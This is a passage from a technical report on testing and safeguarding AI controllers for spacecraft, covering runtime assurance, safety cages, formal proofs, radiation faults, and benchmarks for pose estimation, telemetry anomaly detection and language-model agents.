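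Physical emulation uses robotic arms, drones or nearly frictionless platforms to imitate a spacecraft's motion. If 1 metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a robot's 1-centimetre error becomes a 10-metre error for the controller, so emulation at this scale is a severe test of how the controller handles noise. Emulation is most useful when the system relies on a camera or has to touch another object.

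### A controller that had to avoid the Sun

Hobbs and colleagues applied their framework to a neural network that pointed a small satellite in low Earth orbit. The network chose the direction, and the satellite's attitude control system carried out the turn. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

These requirements conflict when the target is less than 15 degrees from the Sun. To protect the sensor, the controller then has to point it away from the target. The network did this in orbit about 1,250 seconds into the test, when the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from the target while remaining a safe distance from the Sun.

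Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, a set of more detailed ones, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. It skipped physical emulation because the controller did not interpret images. The processor tests showed that the pointing commands were calculated incorrectly and came too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Both problems concerned the connection between the network and the satellite, so more training would probably not have fixed them.

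The ground tests matched the flight closely. The difference in attitude was usually below 5 degrees and was largest while the satellite was settling after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit, but their comparison does not fully support this, because they ran it after the flight and gave the simulators the satellite's actual starting conditions. Engineers do not know these exactly beforehand, so, as the paper acknowledges, tests before a flight can only indicate trends and a likely range of results.

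The flight also covered only one scenario. The team had not yet deliberately introduced sensor or motor faults in its hardware tests, so the close match does not show how the network would respond to a broken wheel.

### A watchdog for the network

A watchdog is software that monitors the quality of a controller's decisions and raises an alert when it predicts that they will get worse. The study's watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model fitted to simulation data. It uses the network's internal activity to estimate how likely the network is to meet both pointing requirements. It also calculates an outlier score, which measures how much the current situation differs from those simulations.

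When the team applied BetterNet to the flight data, its prediction began to worsen at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite lost its target. That would give a scheduler enough time to move an observation. The outlier score correctly stayed low because the simulations had included similar situations.

One correct prediction does not show how often the watchdog would raise a false alarm, or whether the outlier score would rise in a truly unfamiliar situation. The test was also rather easy, because the Sun's path relative to a satellite is predictable and a conventional calculation could probably have forecast the same conflict. A failing wheel would be a better test because it can't be predicted from geometry.

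BetterNet is also fitted to data, so ECSS's advice against using one learned component to guard another applies. The watchdog can still provide useful warnings, but something simpler has to enforce the safety limits. Hobbs and colleagues assign that job to separate "guardrails", whose results they leave to a future paper.

### How runtime assurance works

The guardrails are a form of runtime assurance, which can protect against a human's commands as well as a computer's. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet (2,700 metres) in under ten seconds. Its automatic system calculated that a crash was close, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

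On a spacecraft with a learned controller, the process has four steps:

1. The controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates where the command would take the spacecraft.
3. If the result is within the safety limits, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it is not, the system either switches to a backup controller or alters the command just enough to make it safe.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues simulated a 12-kilogram spacecraft in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021). Its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton in each direction, and its speed limit falls from about 0.61 metres per second at 100 metres from the target to 0.2 at docking.

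Suppose the spacecraft is 100 metres away and closing at 0.58 metres per second when its controller requests full thrust towards the target. Ignoring the small effects of orbital motion, its speed one second later would be 0.66 metres per second, above the speed limit. A filter would cut the thrust to about 0.34 newtons, keeping the spacecraft just within the limit. A backup controller that brakes at full thrust would slow it to 0.50 metres per second.

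If control returns to the network immediately after the backup brakes, the network could request full thrust again. The monitor would allow it because the speed would rise only to 0.58. The monitor would reject the next request, the backup would brake again, and the cycle would repeat. Dunlap and colleagues call this "chattering" and observed it in one of their four designs. A system can prevent it by keeping the backup in control until a condition is met, such as approval from the ground.

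The four designs differ in how they intervene and how they judge safety. Some use a fixed formula, such as the speed limit. Others calculate the path the spacecraft would follow under its backup controller and check that the path is safe. This helps when engineers cannot write a formula for every danger.

| How the monitor judges safety | What it does about an unsafe command | Relative computing time |
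|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Switches to a backup | 1 |
| Fixed formula | Filters the command | 3.3 |
| Predicted backup path | Switches to a backup | 11.3 |
| Predicted backup path | Filters the command | 13.3 |

All four methods kept the simulated spacecraft within its limits. Dunlap and colleagues recommend using filtering in real operations if the computer is fast enough, because filtering interferes least with the main controller and handles several limits better.

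The backup controller steers the spacecraft onto a safe elliptical path around the target, where it can coast without using fuel while people investigate. In practice, small disturbances would slowly change the path, so the spacecraft could not stay there indefinitely.

### Safeguards in orbit

The European machine learning handbook recommends a safety cage that works in much the same way. Engineers define a warning region between normal operation and catastrophe, and write rules that take effect while the spacecraft can still recover. A rule might block a command to accelerate, for example, or force a retreat. The rules have to be strict enough to stop dangerous commands but loose enough to let the network do useful work.

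*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety cage built for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite developed by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. A neural network trained entirely in simulation commanded the satellite's reaction wheels directly. The cage limited the wheels' speed and torque and capped the satellite's turning rate at 20 degrees per second, because faster rotation could strain the antennas and disrupt power and communication. If the satellite exceeded a limit, the cage would switch off the network and send no further commands. InnoCube can idle safely because it generates more power than it uses, even while tumbling.

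The network first rotated the satellite on 30 October 2025. On 17 December it repeated the same 120-degree turn six times, and each time the satellite settled within 1 degree of the target on every axis. The turn took between 44 and 96 seconds in orbit, with an average of 69, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. The simulator therefore underestimated how long the turn would take and predicted almost none of the variation.

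Wheel faults probably explain much of the difference. At low speeds the wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds, and after being switched on they could take up to 20 seconds to respond. The Würzburg simulator did not include these faults, just as DART's simulator did not include errors in velocity readings. The network worked despite the faults, which is better evidence of robustness than a flight that went exactly as simulated.

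In the Sun-avoidance flight, by contrast, the network only chose directions, and the attitude control system controlled the wheels. Agreement between simulation and flight there is weak evidence that the two would agree for a network that controls the motors itself.

The InnoCube network also pointed the satellite more precisely than the standard controller did, which came within 1 degree in only three of seven turns. Nobody had tuned the standard controller for precision, because the satellite's original mission needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. The comparison was therefore unfair, and Djebko and colleagues do not present it as a fair one.

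No experiment triggered the safety cage. That is reassuring about the network, but it doesn't show whether the cage would have stopped a bad network. The University of Würzburg planned further experiments with the controller until the project's funding ended in June 2026.

A demonstration by three American companies leaves a similar gap. Shield AI (2026), a defence company, reports that its Hivemind software ran on a NOVI Space satellite and coordinated it with five virtual satellites, balancing imaging against battery charge and pointing. SAFE, a program from the simulation company Sedaro, checked Hivemind's commands against a model of the spacecraft. Over 24 hours, the satellite carried out 189 commands that SAFE had approved.

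The announcement does not give the number of commands that SAFE rejected. If SAFE rejected none, the 189 approvals could mean either that Hivemind made no mistakes or that SAFE approved everything regardless.

No published evidence from the three flights shows a safeguard blocking a dangerous command in orbit. Operators could test a safeguard without risking the satellite. InnoCube's team can change the cage's limits by radio, so it could temporarily lower the maximum turning rate to 2 degrees per second and command a harmless turn at 3 degrees per second. The cage would fail the test if the network kept control.

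### When the safeguard is wrong

A monitor with false data can approve a dangerous command. If the distance reading in the docking example froze at 100 metres, the monitor would allow a speed of 0.61 metres per second, three times the docking limit, all the way to contact. DART's collision-avoidance function failed in much the same way.

InnoCube had a milder form of this problem. It had no star tracker, a camera that determines attitude from the stars, so the team used gyroscopes both to steer the satellite and to measure the results. Calibration revealed an error of about 0.76 degrees per second on one axis. Uncorrected, the satellite could have drifted 46 degrees off target in a minute while its telemetry showed perfect pointing. The drift would also have been far too slow to trigger the cage. The team corrected the error, but the reported accuracy of 1 degree is still relative to the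 satellite's own gyroscopes.

Bad data can also trigger a safeguard unnecessarily. InnoCube's wheel-speed readings were unreliable below about 350 revolutions per minute, and one jumped by 185 although the satellite's motion did not change. Such a jump was harmless because the cage's tightest speed limit was 700 by then. During the first test, that wheel's limit was 500, so the same jump from 350 could have shut down a healthy controller.

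Even with accurate sensors, the monitor can have a wrong model of the spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn in their 2021 tutorial that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Dunlap and colleagues' simulation could not reveal such a difference because the simulated spacecraft followed the same equations that the safeguards used. The Shield AI demonstration may have had a related weakness because Sedaro's platform was also the main environment for developing and testing Hivemind. An error in the platform's model of the satellite could therefore have affected both the commands and the checks on them.

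Separate sensors and wide safety margins are the best protection. For instance, a monitor can be programmed to treat the target as somewhat closer than measured and the brakes as somewhat weaker than specified, but it will then intervene more often. ECSS also recommends validating the safety cage's inputs, and warns that switching to a backup can take the spacecraft through unsafe states before it reaches a safe one. For example, a retreat that begins with a turn could swing a solar panel into the target.

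### What a proof can establish

Runtime assurance limits the damage a network can do but doesn't prove anything about the network itself. To prove that a small docking network is safe, engineers can start with a range of positions and speeds and calculate every state the spacecraft could reach one step later. If none of these states is unsafe, they repeat the calculation for the next step. This covers infinitely many starting points, which no number of simulations can do.

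The calculation has to overestimate the range at each step to avoid missing a possible state. These overestimates accumulate until the range includes collisions that could never happen, and the proof fails. More variables make this worse. Even Dunlap and colleagues' simplified docking problem, which leaves out rotation and tumbling targets, has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. For a small network, a successful proof might show that the spacecraft obeys its speed limit for a short period from a stated set of starting points. The proof would still depend on the equations of motion being correct and the sensors measuring distance accurately.

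It is usually easier to prove that the safeguard works. The 2021 tutorial explains that this proof does not become harder as the network grows, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when they retrain the network.

Proofs can contain mistakes too. Dunlap and colleagues tried to prove that their thrusters are strong enough to keep the spacecraft within its speed limit anywhere within 10 kilometres of the target. But their formula compares thrust with the acceleration needed and leaves out the spacecraft's mass. In the worst case, the spacecraft must slow down at about 0.29 metres per second squared, but a thrust of 1 newton slows a 12-kilogram spacecraft at only 0.083. The conclusion still appears to hold, because the worst case involves a speed of about 41 metres per second and a separate limit caps the speed along each axis at 10. A computer-checked proof would probably have caught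 the mistake, though it could not confirm that the real thrusters deliver 1 newton.

### Radiation faults

Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, and the effect on a neural network depends greatly on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping its last bit changes the weight by less than one ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into a number 39 digits long.

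A safety cage is better suited to large errors than small ones. An enormous network weight might drive a wheel to its torque limit, and the cage could shut down the network once the satellite turned too fast. A smaller error might leave the satellite pointing a few degrees off target without breaking any of the cage's rules. That would make the network less reliable, but not necessarily unsafe.

InnoCube's network file is about 105 kilobytes, or roughly 840,000 bits, so engineers could simulate flipping each bit individually. Testing every pair of flips would take about 350 billion simulations, so for multiple faults they would have to test a sample. The results would apply only to that network, because retraining changes the weights. InnoCube's flights add little evidence about the effects of bit flips, since each experiment lasted 15 minutes at most.

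Damage to stored weights is relatively easy to detect if the network does not learn in orbit. Its weights should never change, so the spacecraft can regularly compare them with a protected copy and reload them if they differ. This comparison would not catch a fault that corrupts a calculation but leaves the weights intact, so the spacecraft still needs an independent check on the resulting command, preferably on a separate processor that the same fault is unlikely to affect.

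## What do the existing benchmarks for space AI measure?

The Sun-avoidance flight and the InnoCube flights used different satellites, tasks and measures of success, so their results do not show which controller is better. Benchmarks make such comparisons possible. Researchers have built them for estimating a spacecraft's position from images, finding faults in telemetry, and planning and control, and for testing language models on space tasks, but none covers the whole job of operating a spacecraft.

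### Spacecraft pose from images

A spacecraft approaching a damaged satellite needs to know the satellite's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the camera. SPEED+ is the main benchmark for estimating pose from single images. Stanford University's Space Rendezvous Laboratory built it with ESA as the successor to the SPEED dataset.

SPEED+ contains about 60,000 computer-generated images of a small satellite called Tango, which developers use for training and checking progress. The test images are 9,531 photographs of a physical model of Tango in a laboratory. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) describes the two kinds. The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs have soft lighting that imitates sunlight reflected from Earth, and the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs imitate direct sunlight. A network's output does not move the camera, although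 researchers call these hardware-in-the-loop images.

*Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (2026) gives the error score as the sum of two numbers: the position error divided by the true distance, and the orientation error in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). An estimate that is 10 centimetres and 1 degree off at a distance of 10 metres scores about 0.01 + 0.017 = 0.027.

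Dividing the position error by distance is sensible, because a spacecraft has more room for error when it is further away. Adding the rotation error is harder to justify, because which error is more dangerous depends on the manoeuvre. At 10 metres, a rotation error of 1 degree adds as much to the score as a position error of about 17 centimetres.

### The gap between synthetic and real images

Close-range photographs of satellites are scarce, so developers train networks mostly on synthetic images. A network's error can then rise on real photographs, either because it relies on rendering details that photographs lack or because it can't handle glare and shadows that the synthetic images don't reproduce.

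In ESA's 2021–2022 competition, two different teams achieved the lowest average orientation errors, 3.19 degrees on lightbox and 2.73 on sunlamp. The top entrants all used some of the laboratory photographs in training, which made the gap smaller. The network in *FastPose-ViT* (2025), which trained only on synthetic images and calculates the pose directly, had average errors of 12.3 degrees on lightbox and 18.3 on sunlamp.

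Other methods do much better with the same training images, so the gap is not the only reason for those large errors. In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) report average errors of 1.17 degrees on lightbox and 1.56 on sunlamp. The previous best results, from EagerNet, were 1.75 and 2.66. Their network finds 11 known points on the satellite, and conventional geometry then calculates the pose. They started from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model from Meta, and adapted a small part of it to this task.

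Church and Nikolian do not report an error for synthetic images, so their results do not show how much accuracy the network loses on photographs. Earlier work that they cite gives a rough indication. Bergia and colleagues reduced their network's errors by about a fifth by also training it on unlabelled laboratory photographs, which suggests that the difference between synthetic images and photographs accounted for at least that much of its error.

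### Rare failures and a reused test

A good average can hide the errors most likely to cause a collision. Church and Nikolian's best system failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs. Many of these failures were "flips" of more than 30 degrees, in which the network confused the nearly symmetrical satellite with its mirror image. They often came from photographs that were almost black or full of glare.

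At one photograph per second, 13 failures in 9,531 would mean one failure about every 12 minutes. But the photographs show Tango in random poses, so this rate does not apply to a real approach, where bad lighting could last for many images in a row. Most flips gave a plausible distance, so a simple distance check would miss them.

Confidence was a better warning sign. When Church and Nikolian discarded the 2% of photographs on which a simpler version of their network was least confident, no flips remained, though they chose that percentage after seeing the results. A spacecraft can usually manage without an occasional estimate, so the ability to flag unreliable estimates could matter more than a slightly lower average error, but SPEED+ does not score it.

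SPEED+ also makes the task easier than a real approach in several ways:

- Church and Nikolian used the correct answers to crop each photograph around the satellite, as some earlier teams had done. In flight, another program would have to find the satellite first.
- There is only one target satellite, and developers know its exact shape.
- The creators removed badly overexposed photographs, according to *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025). A follow-up set called SHIRT has sequences of images from an approach, but none with the harsh sunlamp lighting.

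Researchers can also tune their systems on the test photographs, because SPEED+ has no separate laboratory photographs for choosing settings. Church and Nikolian checked for this by choosing some settings on half of the photographs and testing on the other half. The errors were 1.22 and 1.52 degrees, so this tuning probably did not affect their result much. Tuning is still a problem for the benchmark, because teams have been comparing designs on the same photographs for years.

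The best accuracy required running networks twelve times per image. On a small computer from a family that has flown in space, that would take about 1.5 seconds at 32 watts. A spacecraft closing at 0.2 metres per second would travel 30 centimetres in that time.

### Faults in telemetry and the problem of labels

For years, researchers tested fault detectors on two NASA datasets, SMAP and MSL. They are named after a soil-moisture satellite and the Mars Science Laboratory mission, which landed the Curiosity rover. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised these and other popular datasets for detecting anomalies. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, list the four flaws that they reported:

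- Some anomalies are trivial, so a very simple rule can find them.
- Anomalies make up an unrealistically large share of the data. This is also why MDA Space's pass rate of 96.6% was misleading.
- Some labels are wrong, so a detector can lose points for a correct answer.
- Faults tend to come near the end of a recording, so a detector can do well by favouring late readings.

With such data, a higher score may not mean a better detector.

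ESA's benchmark was designed to avoid these flaws. It has real telemetry from two missions, covering 14 years and 3.5 years, with more than 700 million readings from each. Fewer than 2% of the readings belong to labelled events, which are spread over long periods of normal operation. Detectors train on the first half of each mission and are tested on the second half, so they never train on data recorded after the readings they are tested on.

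Labelling took several rounds. ESA's anomaly reports gave only approximate times and a small fraction of the affected channels, so machine-learning specialists went through the recordings again with spacecraft engineers. They also ran detection algorithms to find events that people had overlooked. Some mistakes are inevitable, and Kotowski and colleagues invite corrections. Any anomaly missed in this process is still labelled as normal, so a detector that found it would lose points for a false alarm.

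The labels also separate anomalies from "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres and resets, which look unusual but are not faults. The second mission has 613 rare nominal events and 31 anomalies, so a detector that reacts to any sudden change could find most of its labelled events and still be poor at finding faults.

### Why one detected reading can earn too much credit

An anomaly may last for thousands of readings, and operators usually need only one alarm to start investigating. Some researchers therefore use point adjustment, which counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any of them.

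Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, 1,000 of which belong to one long anomaly, and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one reading in the anomaly, so the adjustment counts all 1,000 as detected. It also flags about 90 normal readings, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 1,000 out of about 1,090. Its recall, the share of anomalous readings it found, is 100%. This gives an F1 score of 0.96, which counts as very good under the European machine learning handbook's rule of thumb. Without the adjustment, the same random detector would score about 0.02.

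Counting events instead of readings largely solves this problem. The anomaly then counts as one success, against about 90 false alarms. But event counting also gives a perfect score to a detector whose alarm never stops, because that alarm overlaps every anomaly and the detector never raises a separate false alarm.

ESA's benchmark closes this loophole by changing how it calculates precision:

corrected precision = (events found ÷ (events found + false detections)) × (normal time without an alarm ÷ all normal time)

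A permanent alarm now has a precision of zero. The benchmark combines this precision, P, with recall, R, the share of events found:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

This gives precision more weight than recall. A detector with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with those figures reversed scores 0.44.

The correction is rather mild. A detector could find every anomaly and raise no separate false alarms, but start its alarms so early and end them so late that they cover 10% of normal time. It would still score 0.92, even though operators would face an alarm for more than two hours of an average normal day.

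### What operators asked for

Kotowski and colleagues worked with ESA's spacecraft operations engineers to rank what a detector should do:

1. Avoid false alarms and find real anomalies.
2. Identify the affected subsystems, and then the affected channels.
3. Raise one alarm per anomaly instead of repeating it.
4. Detect the start of the anomaly at the right time.
5. Identify how long the anomaly lasts.

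Avoiding false alarms is the top priority because they waste operators' time and reduce their trust. The engineers would also rather have a detector miss some affected channels than name many irrelevant ones. Many earlier benchmarks emphasised timing, which matters less to these engineers.

The benchmark compares detectors on the first need and moves to the next only if they tie. This follows the engineers' priorities, but scores with three digits rarely tie, so the lower-ranked needs will seldom affect how detectors rank. The engineers' ranking of needs also doesn't include a limit on acceptable false alarms.

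### Results on ESA's benchmark

The first results, from 2024, show how much harder the task becomes with more channels.

| Mission | Best F0.5 on a small group of channels | Best F0.5 on all monitored channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.786 (6 channels) | 0.061 (58 channels) |
| 2 | 0.949 (11 channels) | 0.241 (47 channels) |

The best detector on all of Mission 1's monitored channels found 87% of events, but up to 19 of every 20 detections were false. The best method on all of Mission 2's monitored channels was a simple statistical rule that flags extreme values. The high score on Mission 2's small group is less impressive than it looks, because most events there are rare nominal events with obvious sudden changes. Kotowski and colleagues found that no algorithm could accurately pick out the nine real anomalies among them.

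*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* reports a much higher score from 2026, but it isn't comparable with the earlier scores because the study counted events without ESA's correction. Its neural network, which learns how channels influence one another, scored 0.781 on all of Mission 1's channels, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.63.

The study's figures also contain errors. By its own formula, accuracy can never be higher than precision, but it reports an accuracy of 0.977 for the same network, which is higher than that network's precision. Another network has scores that are identical to four digits on two missions. The 0.781 is promising, but because of these errors, someone needs to repeat the test with ESA's public scoring software.

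Two missions are also a narrow basis for choosing a detector for a third mission. The OPS-SAT benchmark, which *SatMend* (2026) mentions as another source of labelled telemetry, lets developers test their methods on a different satellite.

### Planning and scheduling

Plans are easier to score than fault alarms, because software can calculate whether a plan would work. Two older benchmarks score plans this way. SatNet contains requests for time on the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, and SPOT-5 contains candidate photographs from which an Earth-observation satellite has to choose.

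*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines these two with five new kinds of task and gives them to AI agents built on language models. An agent gets a description of the mission, data files and two hours to write a program that produces a plan. A separate program then checks the plan's timing, geometry and use of resources. A plan that breaks any limit scores zero, and a valid plan's score depends on how much of the mission it achieves.

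| Task | Best AI agent | Best conventional solver |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule observations by agile satellites | 72.9 (GPT-5.4) | 76.0 |
| Cover a region with images | 73.2 (Kimi K2.6) | 86.4 |
| Add relay satellites to a network | 64.9 (GPT-5.4) | 61.8 |
| Design satellites that revisit targets often | 76.5 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 71.0 |
| SatNet | 69.5 (GPT-5.4) | 61.6 |
| SPOT-5 | 61.9 (GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6) | 60.9 |
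| Take pairs of images for 3D views | 68.9 (GPT-5.4) | 96.1 |

The agents beat the conventional solvers on four of the seven tasks. Each task had only five test cases, so small differences mean little, and the solvers do not necessarily find the best possible plan. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

Averages again hide failures. Of 175 runs, 22 ended with an invalid plan and another 16 with a valid plan that scored zero. The agent using Kimi K2.6 produced a valid plan in all 35 cases, but averaged only 0.25 points out of 100 on the 3D imaging task because its photographs seldom formed usable pairs. An operator who checked only that a plan was safe to upload would miss this. The low score is partly due to the benchmark's instructions for that task, which were ambiguous about which sideways direction counted as positive.

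Successful agents often wrote their own orbital model, compared it with the checker and corrected it until the two agreed. This is good engineering when the checker is right, but if the checker had the wrong physics, as DART's simulator did for velocity readings, an agent would copy the mistake and still get a high score. The test also ends when the agent submits its plan, so the agent never has to change the plan in response to problems during the mission.

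### Control and pursuit games

Closed-loop tests of controllers depend on simulators. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. Space Robotics Bench generates varied, realistic scenes, runs many of them at once for training and includes benchmark tasks. Huang and colleagues consider it and similar visual simulators limited in how accurately they model spacecraft motion. Basilisk models orbits and rotation accurately but offers less support for images, physical contact and learning. BSK-RL, a package built on Basilisk, connects it to reinforcement learning.

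Developers would need the strengths of both kinds of simulator for a camera-guided docking, and Huang and colleagues conclude that developers often have to run several simulators together. Using the same simulator does not guarantee comparable results. If two teams use Basilisk with different starting positions, faults and rewards, their scores measure different things.

Competitions fix these choices for all entrants. NASA's Space Robotics Challenge, whose last round ended in 2021, had teams write software for simulated robots on Mars and the Moon. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' 2026 Capture the Satellite Challenge is based on a pursuit game with three spacecraft, in which a "bandit" tries to reach a "lady" and a "guard" tries to keep the bandit away.

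Pursuit games test decisions against an opponent that reacts, but a team's rank depends on who else entered, so a controller could win because its rivals were weak. Winning also does not show how often the controller would collide with another object.

### Language models that operate and analyse

Language models were recently much worse at designing missions. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on a 2023 competition problem that involved planning a fleet of asteroid-mining ships. No attempt produced a valid solution, so the researchers scored the strategies against 26 criteria from experts. The average score rose from 9.3 to 17.2 in two years, but the models still mixed up physical units and missed required positions and speeds.

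That result is now mainly of historical interest. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study produced valid plans in 153 of 175 runs, though on different and probably easier problems. The strategy scores were also open to bias because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the models tested.

#### Remembering the state of a spacecraft

A language model that operates a spacecraft for months has to remember what has already happened. *AstroMemBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,240 tasks set on planetary surfaces, near other satellites and in deep space. In each task, the agent reads 30 records of past events and then acts in a simulation that responds to its commands.

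In one pair of tasks, the agent has to stow a supply line. The tasks differ only in their recorded history, which shows in the first that the line was connected and in the second only that there was a plan to connect it. The agent therefore has to disconnect the line before stowing it in the first task, but should stow it directly in the second. The simulation gives up to 100 points per task for completing the work, leaving the equipment in the right state, meeting safety conditions and saving resources.

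The main tests all used one language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with different memory systems. The ordinary agent averaged 78.2 points. Adding a system that searches stored records for relevant passages raised this to 82.7, the best result when the agent worked without interruption. After a restart, Mem0, which extracts important facts and keeps them up to date, scored 12.25 points higher than the search system. The restart test is at least as relevant as the uninterrupted one, because a spacecraft's computer may restart after a fault.

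The average score can also rise while an important ability gets worse. When the agent automatically shortened its history, its overall score rose by 3.5 points. It improved by 28.7 points at confirming that data had reached Earth, but got 6.2 points worse at reserving energy for later tasks and 9.0 points worse at tracking the combined effects of several operations. An operator might well reject that trade-off, because a spacecraft that runs out of energy can be lost.

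AstroMemBench is closer to real operations than most of these tests because it includes equipment faults, expired safety checks and recovery after an interruption. Its main weakness is that its creators wrote both the histories and the simulation's rules. Each task has a correct answer that the agent can work out from the records, whereas real telemetry may not contain the cause of a fault. The results also cannot show how a stronger language model would perform.

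#### Interpreting other spacecraft

*AstroMind* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can explain what another spacecraft is doing. Its 399 questions are based on simulated orbits, noisy measurements and invented reports of varying reliability. For example, a model may have to decide whether a satellite is keeping its position, approaching another satellite or preparing to attack it.

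Liu and colleagues tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, because larger ones would not fit on a satellite's computer. The best scores, from two different models, were 67.7% for identifying intentions and 66.7% for assessing threats. Because the tested models were small, these scores are weak evidence of what the largest models can do on the ground.

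The main results for the numerical questions can be misleading. The model QwQ had a median error of zero when estimating manoeuvres, but the scoring software could extract a number from only 60 of its 241 answers. Liu and colleagues also found that QwQ often repeated values already given in the question. A benchmark should count an unusable answer as a failure, since an operator cannot act on it. The scoring also depends on another language model, which interprets written answers and grades the reasoning.

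#### Scores that reward the wrong thing

APBench, a set of questions about orbital mechanics, relies even more on wording. *Taramandal-GPT* (2026) reports that each answer's score is the average of a language model's judgement and a measure of the answer's similarity to the reference text. An answer counts as correct if it scores at least 0.6. An answer that gave a manoeuvre as 120 metres per second instead of 12 could be worded almost identically to the reference. If its similarity were 0.95, it would pass even if the judge gave it only 0.3. The Taramandal-GPT system scored between 44% and 56% on the three parts of the benchmark, but the scoring rule makes it hard to know how many of its passing answers would be safe to use on a spacecraft.

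Vals AI's *Time Horizon Index* avoids the problem of wording by having agents fly missions in Kerbal Space Program, a game with simplified orbital physics. Its 30 missions increase in difficulty, ending with the capture of an asteroid and a grand tour. Each is worth one point, with partial credit for steps such as entering orbit or landing. The score is a good measure of how far an agent can get with a long plan, but a poor measure of safety, because a craft that lands and can never take off again still earns credit.

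### How the benchmarks compare

None of the closed-loop benchmarks uses real telemetry or photographs. They have to simulate the spacecraft, so their results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Several benchmarks penalise dangerous or impossible actions, but none sets a score that a system must reach before operators can rely on it. A project that uses a benchmark result in a safety case therefore has to derive that threshold itself, as the wildfire team tried to do with its limit on false alerts.

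| Benchmark | Data | Closed loop? | Faults included? | Hidden test set? | Link to a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED+ | Synthetic images and laboratory photographs | No | No | No | None |
| NASA's SMAP and MSL | Real telemetry | No | Yes | No | None |
| ESA's telemetry benchmark | Real telemetry | No | Yes | No | Follows operators' priorities, but has no pass mark |
| AstroAgentBench | Simulated missions, some with real satellites' orbits | No | No | No, the test cases are public | Plans that break physical limits score zero |
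| AstroMemBench | Simulated tasks and histories | Yes | Yes | Hidden only from the agent | Scores safety conditions, but has no pass mark |
| AstroMind | Simulated orbits adjusted to match real observations | No | Yes, in some questions | No | None |

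## What would a shared benchmark for space autonomy have to contain?

In a September 2026 survey of AI for space robots, Huang and colleagues found that researchers usually test perception, planning, control and recovery from failure separately. No common benchmark covers the full closed loop, in which a robot observes its target, decides what to do, acts and recovers from failures. Separate tests can miss faults that pass from one part of the system to another, as DART's false navigation data did.

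The survey covers robots that inspect, grip or repair things, but benchmarks for other spacecraft are similarly fragmented. Wu and colleagues, for example, run their spacecraft agents in a closed loop, but mainly to compare memory systems. *SatOps-Decision* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an unpublished manuscript on SatelliteOpsGym, a benchmark that covers satellite operations from fault diagnosis to recovery. SatelliteOpsGym may fill part of the gap.

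No organisation has published a full specification for a shared benchmark. Most of the pieces already exist, though some come from aviation and chemical engineering.

### Conditions to cover

A benchmark must first state its operational domain, including the type of spacecraft, its orbit, its sensors, the actions the AI may take and how long it must operate without contact with Earth. Its safety limits must also suit that spacecraft. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on emergencies in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, and traced every safety limit to a clause in the aircraft's handbook. Several models gave reasons that sounded sensible in general but contradicted the handbook. A space benchmark could similarly trace its limits to the mission's hazard analysis, although this is an inference from the aviation work.

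Huang and colleagues call for benchmarks that include normal, anomalous and failure states. Normal runs are needed to count false alarms. For faults, *OperAItor* (2026) is a useful model from chemical engineering. Its developers built 20 scenarios from ten faults, some of which occur two or three at a time. They first simulated each scenario without AI to set the period in which an AI could intervene. The simulation continues after the fault ends to test whether the plant recovers.

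Unforeseen conditions are harder to include. A benchmark's designers cannot write scenarios they have not thought of, but they can at least withhold some types of fault from developers. No published space benchmark appears to do this, but Mei and colleagues' results suggest that it would be worthwhile. Their model, which decides whether a satellite should switch to a backup communications link, answered 85.3% of test questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 47.4% when they presented the same facts as sentences instead of structured data, and a new type of fault would probably be a harder test than new wording.

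### How to run the tests

Mei and colleagues' results are also a good argument for closed-loop runs. Training their model on satellite decisions doubled its score on fixed questions, from 42.5%. They then tested both versions in 24 simulated events with a running clock, while conventional software checked each proposal. The trained version recovered from four or five events and the untrained version from eight. The software could block bad proposals but not replace them with good ones. With only 24 events, the difference between the versions is uncertain, but the number of recoveries clearly did not double along with the score.

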